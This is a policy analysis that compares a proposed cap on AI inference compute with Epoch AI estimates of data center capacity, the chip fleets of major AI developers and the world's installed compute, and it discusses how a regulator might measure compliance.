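Chips rarely reach their peak rate, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. Epoch AI compared its theoretical model of inference with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia chips. The model fit the runs best with chips reaching 65% of their peak rate in the stages limited by arithmetic. Generating output is usually limited by memory bandwidth instead, so utilization over a whole service is lower.

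If the cap counts only the operations actually done, low utilization allows more hardware:

| Utilization | H100s, 16-bit | GB200s, 16-bit | GB200s, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (cap counted at peak) | 101,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| 65% | 155,000 | 61,500 | 15,400 |
| 30% | 337,000 | 133,000 | 33,300 |
| 10% | 1,010,000 | 400,000 | 100,000 |

If the cap limits operations actually performed, an operator running at 10% utilization could have ten times as many chips as under a cap on peak speed. Aguirre's text supports both versions. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* define the rate by operations actually performed, but the governor requirement covers any cluster "capable of" 10^18 FLOP/s, which means peak speed.

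A regulator could check the peak much more easily, by counting chips and comparing the total with the manufacturer's sales records, and the result would not depend on what the operator ran that day. The export rule also adds up chips' rated performance.

Measuring an achieved rate requires a meter. *Keep the Future Human* suggests building one into chips, so that a governor could license a set amount of computing time, operations or tokens and require new permission once it is used up. The regulator would have to trust the meter or the operator's own records, and would need rules for work that never reaches the user. For example, many providers use a small "draft" model to predict several tokens ahead, and the main model checks the predictions all at once and discards the wrong ones. Aguirre's definition would include the discarded work, but an operator that calculated its rate from delivered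 tokens would leave it out.

A limit on achieved rates would also leave operators with a lot of spare capacity. An operator with a million H100s at 10% utilization could go far above the cap by improving its software or changing its workload, without buying more chips. A limit on peak rates would prevent this, but it is much stricter. At the same 10% utilization, a cluster at the peak limit would achieve only 10^19 FLOP/s. A regulator could compromise by assuming a standard utilization. If the standard were one third, the peak limit would be 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and an inspector could still check it by counting chips.

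### Power at the cap

By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 draws up to 700 watts, a GB200 chip 1,200 and a GB300 chip 1,400. *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, from Tom's Hardware, puts a Rubin chip at roughly 1,800. The 72 chips in a GB200 rack can therefore draw 86 kilowatts in total, and the 72 in a Rubin rack about 130.

A data center also needs power for ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2.5 kilowatts of site power per chip. That is about 1.4 times what the chip itself draws. The table applies the same ratio to the older chips and counts the cap in peak FLOP per second.

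| Chip | Site power per chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 kW | 98 MW | 49 MW | – |
| GB200 | 1.7 kW | 67 MW | 33 MW | 17 MW |
| GB300 | 1.9 kW | 78 MW | 39 MW | 13 MW |
| Rubin | 2.5 kW | 63 MW | 14 MW | 7 MW |

These figures are rough and probably low, since they start from a supplier's own design. The H100 figure is the least reliable, because air-cooled servers use more power for fans and cooling, and 101,000 H100s may need closer to 140 megawatts.

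Nvidia's 100-megawatt site would run at 1.6 times the cap in 16-bit, 7 times in 8-bit and 14 times in 4-bit. Electricity use alone would be a poor test of compliance. A cluster of Rubin chips could reach the cap in 8-bit with 14 megawatts, while H100s with the same power would reach less than a third of it. Senator Sanders's data center moratorium would not cover that Rubin cluster, because it would apply only above 20 megawatts.

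### Purchase cost

If GB200 chips cost the same as the B200s in Aguirre's footnote, a cluster at the cap would cost $2 billion at 16-bit precision, $1 billion at 8-bit and $500 million at 4-bit. H100s, at an assumed $30,000 each, would cost about $3 billion at 16-bit and $1.5 billion at 8-bit. These sums cover only the chips, not the building, its power supply or most of the network.

Reaching the cap at low precision could be cheaper with Rubin chips than with B200s, even if each Rubin chip costs much more. At an assumed $100,000 each, twice the B200's price, enough Rubin chips to reach the cap would cost $2.5 billion at 16-bit precision, but about $570 million at 8-bit and $290 million at 4-bit.

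Aguirre also cites a study in which the cost of a given level of computing performance fell by about 30% a year. At that pace, a cluster that costs $2 billion today would cost about $340 million in five years.

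## Single data centers measured against the cap

At the end of November 2026, the world's largest AI data center was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which is 29 times the cap in 8-bit operations and almost 15 times in 16-bit operations. Dozens of smaller sites also have a peak rate above 10^20 operations per second.

### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

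Few companies publish what their data centers contain, so the estimates mostly come from outside evidence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers work. They find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, in which an AI data center differs from a warehouse by its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substation. They then go through four steps:

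1. Count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so this gives the site's IT power, meaning the power available to its computing hardware.
2. Work out which chips the site probably uses, from company disclosures or from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.
3. Divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.
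4. Multiply the number of chips by the peak dense 8-bit rate of each.

Permits and public statements provide a check on the estimates. For one Google building in Omaha, the cooling model gave 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147. The method can also produce large errors. The researchers first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooler for another.

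Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For computing capacity, it uses a factor of 1.3 for the record-holding sites, which it has studied most closely, and 1.5 for the others.

Colossus 2 is one of the better-documented sites, because SpaceX described its chips in a filing for investors. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing lists 110,000 GB200 chips, then 110,000 GB300s, then an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Cooling and power equipment at the site suggested that the expansion was running by mid-June 2026. At peak rates, those 440,000 chips compare with the cap of 100,000 PFLOP/s as follows:

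- 8-bit: 440,000 chips × 5 PFLOP/s = 2.2 million PFLOP/s, or 22 times the cap
- 16-bit: 440,000 chips × 2.5 PFLOP/s = 1.1 million PFLOP/s, or 11 times the cap

### The single-site record since 2024

The first Colossus, also in Memphis, reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, almost exactly the cap in 16-bit operations. The table shows the record from then on, using the latest available estimate for each date.

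| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the cap, 8-bit | Multiple of the cap, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 300,000 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
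| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 | 14 | 6.8 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 22 | 11 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 29 | 15 |

The February 2025 figure is fairly reliable. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* attributes it to 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, numbers that Musk gave publicly. The largest site therefore already had twice the capped capacity, measured in 16-bit FLOP per second, Aguirre's standard unit, when *Keep the Future Human* appeared the following month.

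The table omits Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, which Epoch AI listed in June 2026 as the largest in the world, at 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, updated in October, lowers the May estimate to 419,000. Meta houses many of the chips in weatherproof tents, and the update treats several of the tents as unfinished in May. By the end of August, an infrared drone video showed heat coming from the roof vents of four tents, which raised the estimate to 536,000. The current figure of 770,000 is less certain because it relies on documents about when the site's gas power plants would be ready.

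Using the data available in June, Epoch AI calculated that the single-site record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. When it varied the data at random to allow for errors, most of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The trend still holds after the correction to Prometheus, since growth from 100,000 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents in 27 months is almost four doublings, or about one every seven months.

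Epoch AI did not expect any site to become much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 may reach 1,824,000 H100-equivalents in early 2027, or 36 times the cap in 8-bit and 18 times in 16-bit. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the data center company QTS, may eventually become larger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the projection for that site fell on October 30 from 3,669,000 H100-equivalents to 2,251,000. The lower figure is based on about 197,000 Rubin chips and 202,000 B300s (the chips in Nvidia's GB300 racks).

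The Cedar Rapids site would reach 45 times the cap at 8-bit precision but only about 13 times at 16-bit, because Rubin is much faster at low precision. Compared with Colossus 2 today, it would be about 50% larger at 8-bit and slightly smaller at 16-bit.

### The largest sites in late 2026

The five largest sites are all in the United States, and each is at least seven times over the cap in 16-bit operations.

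| Site | Chip owner | Known users | H100-equivalents | Multiple, 8-bit | Multiple, 16-bit | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 29 | 15 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 20 | 10 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 16 | 8.1 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 15 | 7.6 | 676 MW |
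| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 15 | 7.6 | 636 MW |

The New Carlisle estimate is better supported for the first seven buildings than for the next two. Amazon cools its chips there with outside air, so there is little equipment to count in satellite images. In October 2025, an Amazon executive said that about 500,000 chips were running there, which fits the estimate for the first seven buildings. But the latest increase, from 686,000 to 818,000 H100-equivalents, assumes that two more buildings opened on a typical schedule. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* notes that both still had generators or cooling under construction in the last image, from June.

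Errors of this size don't change the result for the largest sites. If New Carlisle had only half its estimated capacity, that capacity would still be four times the cap at 16-bit precision.

Abilene, which gets most of its capacity from B300s, has about 41 megawatts of IT power for each multiple of the cap in 8-bit. Nvidia's reference design implied only 33 to 39 megawatts for similar chips, even with cooling included, so that design does look optimistic. Epoch AI's researchers assume a standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, a complete data center like Abilene at exactly the cap would cost about $1.5 billion in 8-bit, or $3.1 billion in 16-bit.

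### How many sites exceed the cap

Epoch AI's June 2026 data include 39 operating sites, of which 34 exceeded the cap in 8-bit and 25 in 16-bit. In the same data, eight sites exceeded the cap in 8-bit at the beginning of March 2025, and only two, Colossus 1 and Microsoft's Project Osmium, exceeded it in 16-bit. Aguirre's number was therefore close to the capacity of the largest data centers when he proposed it, but fifteen months later most sites on the list exceeded it.

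The 16-bit count is approximate, because about a dozen of the 39 sites were so close to the cap that a 1.5-fold error could move them across it. Later revisions have gone both up and down. Lake Mariner, a site in New York that Anthropic uses, had an estimated 110,000 H100-equivalents in the June data. By October the estimate had fallen to 59,000, just over the cap in 8-bit, and then new chips raised it to 293,000.

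All these counts use peak rates. If the cap instead limited achieved rates and every site ran at 30% utilization, about 17 of the 39 sites would exceed it in 8-bit and six in 16-bit. Colossus 2, at its present size, would still reach almost nine times the cap in 8-bit. At 10% utilization, it would reach nearly three times the cap in 8-bit and one and a half times in 16-bit.

The number of sites over the cap is probably higher today. Epoch AI now covers 99 sites, and the additions since June include two Meta sites, in Aiken and Los Lunas, that exceed the cap under both readings. Epoch AI estimates that its records cover 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The sites it misses are mostly smaller, but even a fairly small site by current standards can exceed the cap, especially at 8-bit precision.

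### The Horinger site in China

Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is so close to the cap that whether it complies could depend on the choice of numerical precision. It is one of the largest AI data centers in China, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity at only 7% of Colossus 2's. Since Colossus 2's latest expansion, the share has fallen to about 5.5%.

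The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the north zone, where the buildings have too few cooling towers for AI chips. They found four suitable buildings in the other two zones and concluded that three were running. In satellite images, some cooling fans had colored "ghosts", a sign that they were turning, and water vapor seemed to be rising from a tower. From the cooling equipment and Huawei's chip sales, Cottier and Bye estimated that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents.

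Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the site's peak rate as 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, or 1.6 times the cap. For the 16-bit rate, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports 300 PFLOP/s for a system of 384 910Cs:

- Per chip: 300 / 384 = 0.78 PFLOP/s
- All the 910Cs: 105,000 × 0.78 = about 82,000 PFLOP/s, or 0.82 times the cap

The 910Bs are too few and too slow to make up the difference. So Horinger is over the cap at 8-bit precision but under it at 16-bit.

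A rule that counted only *floating-point* operations would also favor Huawei. The 910C does its 8-bit arithmetic on integers, so the fastest rate that counted would be its 16-bit rate, and the site would be below the cap even if the regulator measured capacity at 8-bit precision.

Epoch AI expects the site's fourth building to start operating around December 22, 2026, bringing the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents. That would be just over the cap in 16-bit and about twice the cap in 8-bit. Another building may raise that to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

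The uncertainty about the chips matters as much as the choice of precision. Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval for the current Horinger site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.7 to 2.8 times the cap in 8-bit and 0.4 to 1.4 times in 16-bit. Satellite images therefore can't be used to tell whether the site exceeds the cap at either precision, and a regulator would need an inspection or Huawei's own records. For Colossus 2, the images and the investor filing are easily enough.

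### Why a site is not the same as a system

A site's total capacity is an upper limit on what a system running entirely within it can do. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, and have the same operator or chip owner. The buildings don't have to share a network, so a single site may contain several clusters. Colossus 2's first batch of 110,000 GB200s alone would reach 5.5 times the cap in 8-bit and 2.75 times the cap in 16-bit.

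Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* notes that a facility can also run many workloads at once or be divided among its users. Three companies use Colossus 2, for example, and outsiders often don't know how a site's customers divide it. The companies also use their chips for experiments and training new models, as well as inference.

If, for illustration, the three companies had equal shares of Colossus 2 and each used half its share for inference, each company's inference hardware would have a peak rate of 4.9 times the cap in 8-bit, or 2.4 times in 16-bit. If the cap applied to clusters and each company's inference chips formed one cluster, all three would exceed it. Probably none would exceed a cap on causally connected systems, since most conversations would be unrelated.

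A single team of agents would nonetheless reach the cap by using about 3.4% of Colossus 2's chips at their peak 8-bit rate, or 7% at their peak 16-bit rate. At 30% utilization, the team would need about 11% or 23% of the chips. To rule this out in advance, a regulator could require the owner to divide the site into separate clusters below the cap, with at least 30 clusters at the peak 8-bit rate or 15 at the peak 16-bit rate. The regulator would also have to restrict traffic between clusters, because cooperating agents can work over slow connections.

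A system can also extend beyond one site. Epoch AI notes that companies have linked separate campuses into a single training cluster, although not yet at the largest scale. Serving a model from several sites is much easier, because each site can hold its own copies. Anthropic, for example, has all of Colossus 1, part of Colossus 2 and a large presence at New Carlisle, so it could devote more computing power to one model than it has at any single site.

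## The compute fleets of the major AI providers

At the end of 2025, each of the five largest American AI developers had a fleet with a peak rate of at least six times the cap, by Epoch AI's central estimates. The estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) and include all the chips a developer uses for research, training and inference. The ranges are 90% intervals.

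| Developer | Millions of H100e | Multiple of the cap, 8-bit | Multiple of the cap, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 34 (25–43) | 17 (12–22) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 31 (20–50) | 16 (10–25) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 24 (17–34) | 12 (8–17) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 20 (12–32) | 10 (6–16) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 12 (11–14) | 6 (5–7) |

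Each major AI developer's total computing capacity was already well above the cap when Aguirre proposed it in March 2025. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, which is almost exactly the cap in 16-bit operations. For the end of 2024, Epoch AI's central estimates range from 203,000 for SpaceXAI to 420,000 for DeepMind, or two to four times the cap in 16-bit operations.

### Using chips and owning them

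OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Epoch AI counts a rented chip as part of the tenant's fleet. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly 100 times the cap at 8-bit precision, but its AI lab, DeepMind, used less than a third of that. Of the rest, some were still awaiting installation, and others ran Google's other products or served cloud customers, including Anthropic.

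A regulator would have to make the same choice. If the cap applied to owners, it would fall mainly on the cloud companies, many of whose customers are unrelated to one another. If it applied to users, the regulator would need to see rental contracts, which can change quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the site has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, so at 8-bit precision this one contract moved more than five times the capped capacity from one developer to another. Google, which rents chips to Anthropic, has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX.

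"Use" here means that a developer has the chips available, even if some of them are idle. The estimates do not include utilization.

### How Epoch AI makes the estimates

Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so the researchers estimate each fleet's size with a Monte Carlo model built from the available evidence. They give every uncertain input a range of plausible values, draw a random value from each range, calculate the fleet's size, and repeat this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the 90% interval excludes the lowest and highest 5% of results.

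Of the five developers, only OpenAI has published its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales. The mix matters because a gigawatt, with servers and networking included, can run about 690,000 H100s or about 480,000 GB200s, which are equivalent to 1.2 million H100s.

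The researchers also estimated OpenAI's compute by dividing its reported cloud spending by typical rental prices. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 506,000 and 384,000.

The power figure for Anthropic comes from a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. The gap may be due partly to cheaper chips, since Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, and partly to growth late in the year. In any case, the New Carlisle site alone had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the time, so Anthropic must have been far above the cap.

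DeepMind's estimate starts from Google's purchases:

- Chips Google owned: 4.98 million H100e
- Installed and running, at 69%: 3.42 million
- Used by DeepMind, at 46%: 1.58 million

The last percentage is mostly a guess. Google has said that about half of its AI computing went to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and that DeepMind used 57% of the other half, but its ranges for both numbers are wide.

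Meta poses a similar problem, because it also runs large AI models that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI lab gets about half of the company's working chips, an assumption it calls "vibe-sy". SpaceXAI's fleet is much better documented because of its parent's filings. The published estimates differ slightly, at 615,000 in the announcement and 635,000 in the documentation, a difference of less than half the cap.

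### Serving users and doing research

The cap limits only inference, so comparing it with a provider's whole fleet overstates how far the provider's service exceeds it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development, including training. If the split was the same at the end of the year, about 870,000 H100-equivalents were serving users. Their peak throughput is 17 times the cap at 8-bit precision, or 9 times at 16-bit.

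For Anthropic, only an upper limit on the serving share is known. Most of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, so less than half went to serving. That share of its fleet would be less than 12 times the cap in 8-bit and 6 times in 16-bit. The share seems to have stayed low. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Spending is an imperfect guide to the number of chips, but even a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 would have been about six times the cap in 8-bit and three times in 16-bit.

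No reliable split is known for the other three. The evidence for DeepMind is weak. Its parent company's research budget suggests that DeepMind used around a million H100-equivalents for research, which would leave about 580,000 for serving. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took 40% of Google's computing, which would leave only about 200,000 for serving, but Epoch AI notes that this estimate is hard to reconcile with Google's account of its cloud share.

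The exact split hardly matters if the cap applies to peak rates. For its serving chips to stay below the cap, a developer would have had to use less than the following share of its fleet for serving:

| Developer | 8-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Google DeepMind | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Anthropic | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 5.1% | 10% |
| SpaceXAI | 8.2% | 16% |

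OpenAI and Anthropic were almost certainly above these shares. DeepMind probably was too, since Gemini answers queries in Google Search as well as in its own app. SpaceXAI and Meta had smaller AI services for their size, so it is less certain that they were above the shares, especially in 16-bit.

Inference also happens outside the serving fleet. Researchers use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and a model in training may generate millions of practice answers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. A regulator that looked only at customer traffic would miss this work. A company could also move chips between research and serving without buying any more.

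### Operations actually performed

The comparison changes a great deal if the cap limits achieved rates instead of peak rates. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total inference while working out how many human workers AI could match. It started from a fleet of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which 44%, or about 480,000, ran models for users. It assumed that these chips achieved 5% to 30% of their peak rate, and arrived at around 10^25 FLOP a day.

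- Average rate: 10^25 / 86,400 seconds = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s
- Peak 8-bit rate of the same chips: 480,000 × 1.98 × 10^15 = 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s
- Implied utilization: 1.2 / 9.5 = about 12%

OpenAI's entire service, with hundreds of millions of users, was running almost exactly at the cap of 10^20 FLOP per second, although its chips had a peak rate more than nine times as high.

That agreement is partly luck, because the estimate is rough. The service would have run at about half the cap with 5% utilization and at nearly three times the cap with 30%. Both figures would be somewhat higher if newer chips ran in 4-bit, as Epoch AI assumed. The chip count is better supported. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025, it would have had about 1.2 million by October.

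Usage data give a slightly lower estimate. Epoch AI estimated that ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day, averaging 4,000 tokens each, and that other software using OpenAI's models added a quarter as many tokens, for a total of 20 trillion tokens a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. That comes to 2 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP a day, or 0.2 to 1.4 times the cap. Together, the two methods suggest that the true rate was within a factor of a few of the cap, and more likely below three times the cap than above it.

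These are daily averages, so the rate in the busiest hours would have been higher. But if the regulator weighted operations by bit length, the 1.2 × 10^20 8-bit operations would count as about 0.6 × 10^20 16-bit operations, well below the cap.

No comparable study exists for the other developers. As an illustration, suppose that each of the five used half its fleet for serving at the end of 2025, at the 12% utilization implied for OpenAI. The achieved rates would then have been:

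- OpenAI: 2.1 times the cap
- Google DeepMind: 1.9 times
- Anthropic: 1.4 times
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.2 times
- SpaceXAI: 0.7 times

All five are within about a factor of two of the cap, and the uncertainty in utilization alone is larger than that. Anthropic would fall just below the cap if a third of its fleet, rather than half, were serving inference. So a cap on operations performed would have been close to the size of a leading AI service in 2025, while a cap on peak rates would have been far below it.

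### Growth during 2026

Epoch AI's modeled estimates for the five developers end in December 2025, and it adds only a rough mid-2026 figure for SpaceXAI. Figures for late 2026 must therefore be extrapolated from spending, power and known sites.

Anthropic's spending is the best documented because the company has filed to go public. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), including $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). It spent another $9.863 billion in the third quarter. Sacra puts the total for the first nine months at $18.8 billion, up from $4.4 billion in the same period of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

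Anthropic's chip count has probably grown more slowly than its spending. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that compute bought on short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals. Sacra puts spending on the short-term compute at $5 billion. The price difference can be large. Google's deal with SpaceX costs $920 million a month for the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s, or roughly $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with $1.30 to $1.60 for long-term contracts in August 2025.

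If Anthropic paid $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent for the short-term compute and $1.50 for the rest, its third-quarter bill would have covered about 2 million H100-equivalents. That is 39 times the cap at 8-bit precision and 20 times at 16-bit precision. The true number may be higher, since Anthropic's long-term contracts include many cheaper Google and Amazon chips. The lower limit is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the combined total at Colossus 1 and New Carlisle, which is nearly as much as Anthropic's fleet a year ago.

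*AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) forecasts that Anthropic's power capacity will grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026 and 9.5 in 2027. At the efficiency of its 2025 fleet, 5 gigawatts would power about 4.3 million H100-equivalents, or 86 times the cap at 8-bit precision and 43 times at 16-bit. If the lower estimate from spending is anywhere near right, reaching 5 gigawatts in 2026 would require an enormous expansion at the end of the year.

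OpenAI has published less, but its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. If its fleet also tripled, it would have about 5.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, which is just over 100 times the cap in 8-bit and about 50 times the cap in 16-bit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggested in May that capacity might quadruple instead, because newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt. That would give about 7 million H100-equivalents. If many of the new chips are Rubins, the 16-bit multiple would be lower than these figures imply.

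SpaceXAI's compute is harder to estimate because its parent, SpaceX, now rents some of its capacity to other companies. Epoch AI estimates that in mid-2026, after Anthropic had taken Colossus 1, SpaceX had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents left for its own lab, or 22 times the cap in 8-bit and 11 times in 16-bit. Some of Colossus 2 may also have gone to Anthropic. Google was due to take about 280,000 H100-equivalents after that, and SpaceX has continued to expand Colossus 2.

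Recent evidence for DeepMind and Meta shows growth, but not how much of it went to their AI labs. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than DeepMind's estimated fleet at the end of 2025, but some of those chips were probably for Google's cloud customers.

### Chinese providers

No sound estimates exist for individual Chinese developers. Epoch AI says it began with American developers because it knows that part of the industry better, though the leading Chinese labs would in principle belong in the data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups together all chips sold to Chinese companies and leaves out smuggled ones. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have disclosed enough for Epoch AI to break down their spending, but estimating their chip numbers from this would also require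 knowing what they paid for the chips.

Rented capacity makes the problem worse, because a Chinese developer may use chips in other countries. At least one Chinese company, Huawei, operates hardware close to the cap at its Horinger site, but this does not show how much of that hardware any single AI developer uses.

### Which providers would exceed the cap

The table shows where each provider will probably stand relative to the cap in late 2026 under each of the three readings of "system". For the model reading, it gives results for both ways of measuring the rate.

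| Provider | Connected system | Cluster, at peak | All copies of a model, at peak | All copies of a model, operations done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably under | Over | Over | Probably over |
| Anthropic | Probably under | Over | Over | Near the cap or over |
| Google DeepMind | Probably under | Depends on how pods count | Probably over | Unknown |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Probably under | Over | Probably over | Unknown |
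| SpaceXAI | Probably under | Over | Probably over | Unknown |

The cluster column assumes that the chips at a large site share a fast network. Meta, for example, built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, and has since built the much larger Prometheus site. The H100 cluster's capacity is twice the cap in 8-bit and just below it in 16-bit. Google's case is less clear because it groups its chips into pods. Each TPU7x pod reaches 43% of the cap in 8-bit, so DeepMind would comply if each pod counted as a cluster, but three linked pods would exceed the cap.

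If the cap is read as applying to each model, the entries for OpenAI and Anthropic rest on the extrapolations above. If half of OpenAI's 5.2 million H100-equivalents serve users, its service runs at about six times the cap at 12% utilization and 2.6 times at 5%. For Anthropic, a quarter of 2 million H100-equivalents at 12% utilization would be 1.2 times the cap, which is too close to tell whether its service exceeds it. A company with several popular models would also divide these rates among them, so one model could be under the cap even if the whole service was over it.

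Copies of a provider's models on other companies' machines would count toward the cap too. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which by a high estimate from Epoch AI takes up to a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's own fleet. At the end of 2025, that much computing would have been almost nine times the cap, measured at peak 8-bit performance. OpenAI may not control those chips, and since April 2026 it has received no share of the revenue from them. The cap could therefore make OpenAI responsible for traffic that it neither handles nor profits from. The estimate of Anthropic's fleet already includes its equivalent arrangements, because Anthropic pays for the computing. They made up roughly 10% of its total in 2025.

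If the cap applies to each connected system, ordinary service would not put any of the five providers over it, because unrelated conversations count separately. To reach the cap at 12% utilization, a single system would have needed about a quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, or about 8% of a fleet three times as large. A company could assemble such a system for an important research problem, but there is no public evidence that any has.

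Training could be an exception. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt problems, and the results change the weights that all the copies use next. Under Aguirre's definition, those copies are causally connected even if they never exchange a message. A run on 100,000 GB200s at 20% of their peak 8-bit rate would reach 10^20 FLOP/s. SpaceX installed more chips than that in the first phase of Colossus 2, so the research half of a provider's fleet could exceed this version of the cap before its public service did.

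## The world's installed AI compute

Chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the total had probably reached about 47 million by early December 2026. The later figure is an extrapolation, so the conversion starts from the earlier one:

- All chips sold, peak 8-bit rate: 20 million × 1.98 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s
- The cap's share in 8-bit: 50,500 / 20 million = 0.25%
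- The cap's share in 16-bit: 101,000 / 20 million = 0.5%

If all those chips ran at their peak 8-bit rate, they would reach Aguirre's total limit of 10^27 operations in about seven hours, compared with 116 days for a single system at the cap.

### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Chip companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines separate estimates for the largest designers, mainly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia's chips make up more than 60% of the computing power. For those, the researchers take the revenue that Nvidia reports from AI hardware each quarter, divide it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and then divide by each model's average price. For the B200 in the first quarter of 2025, the figures are roughly:

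- Revenue: $19.3 billion
- Chips, at $37,000 each: 521,000
- H100-equivalents, at 2.53 per chip: 1.32 million

That is 26 times the cap in 8-bit, from three months' sales of one chip.

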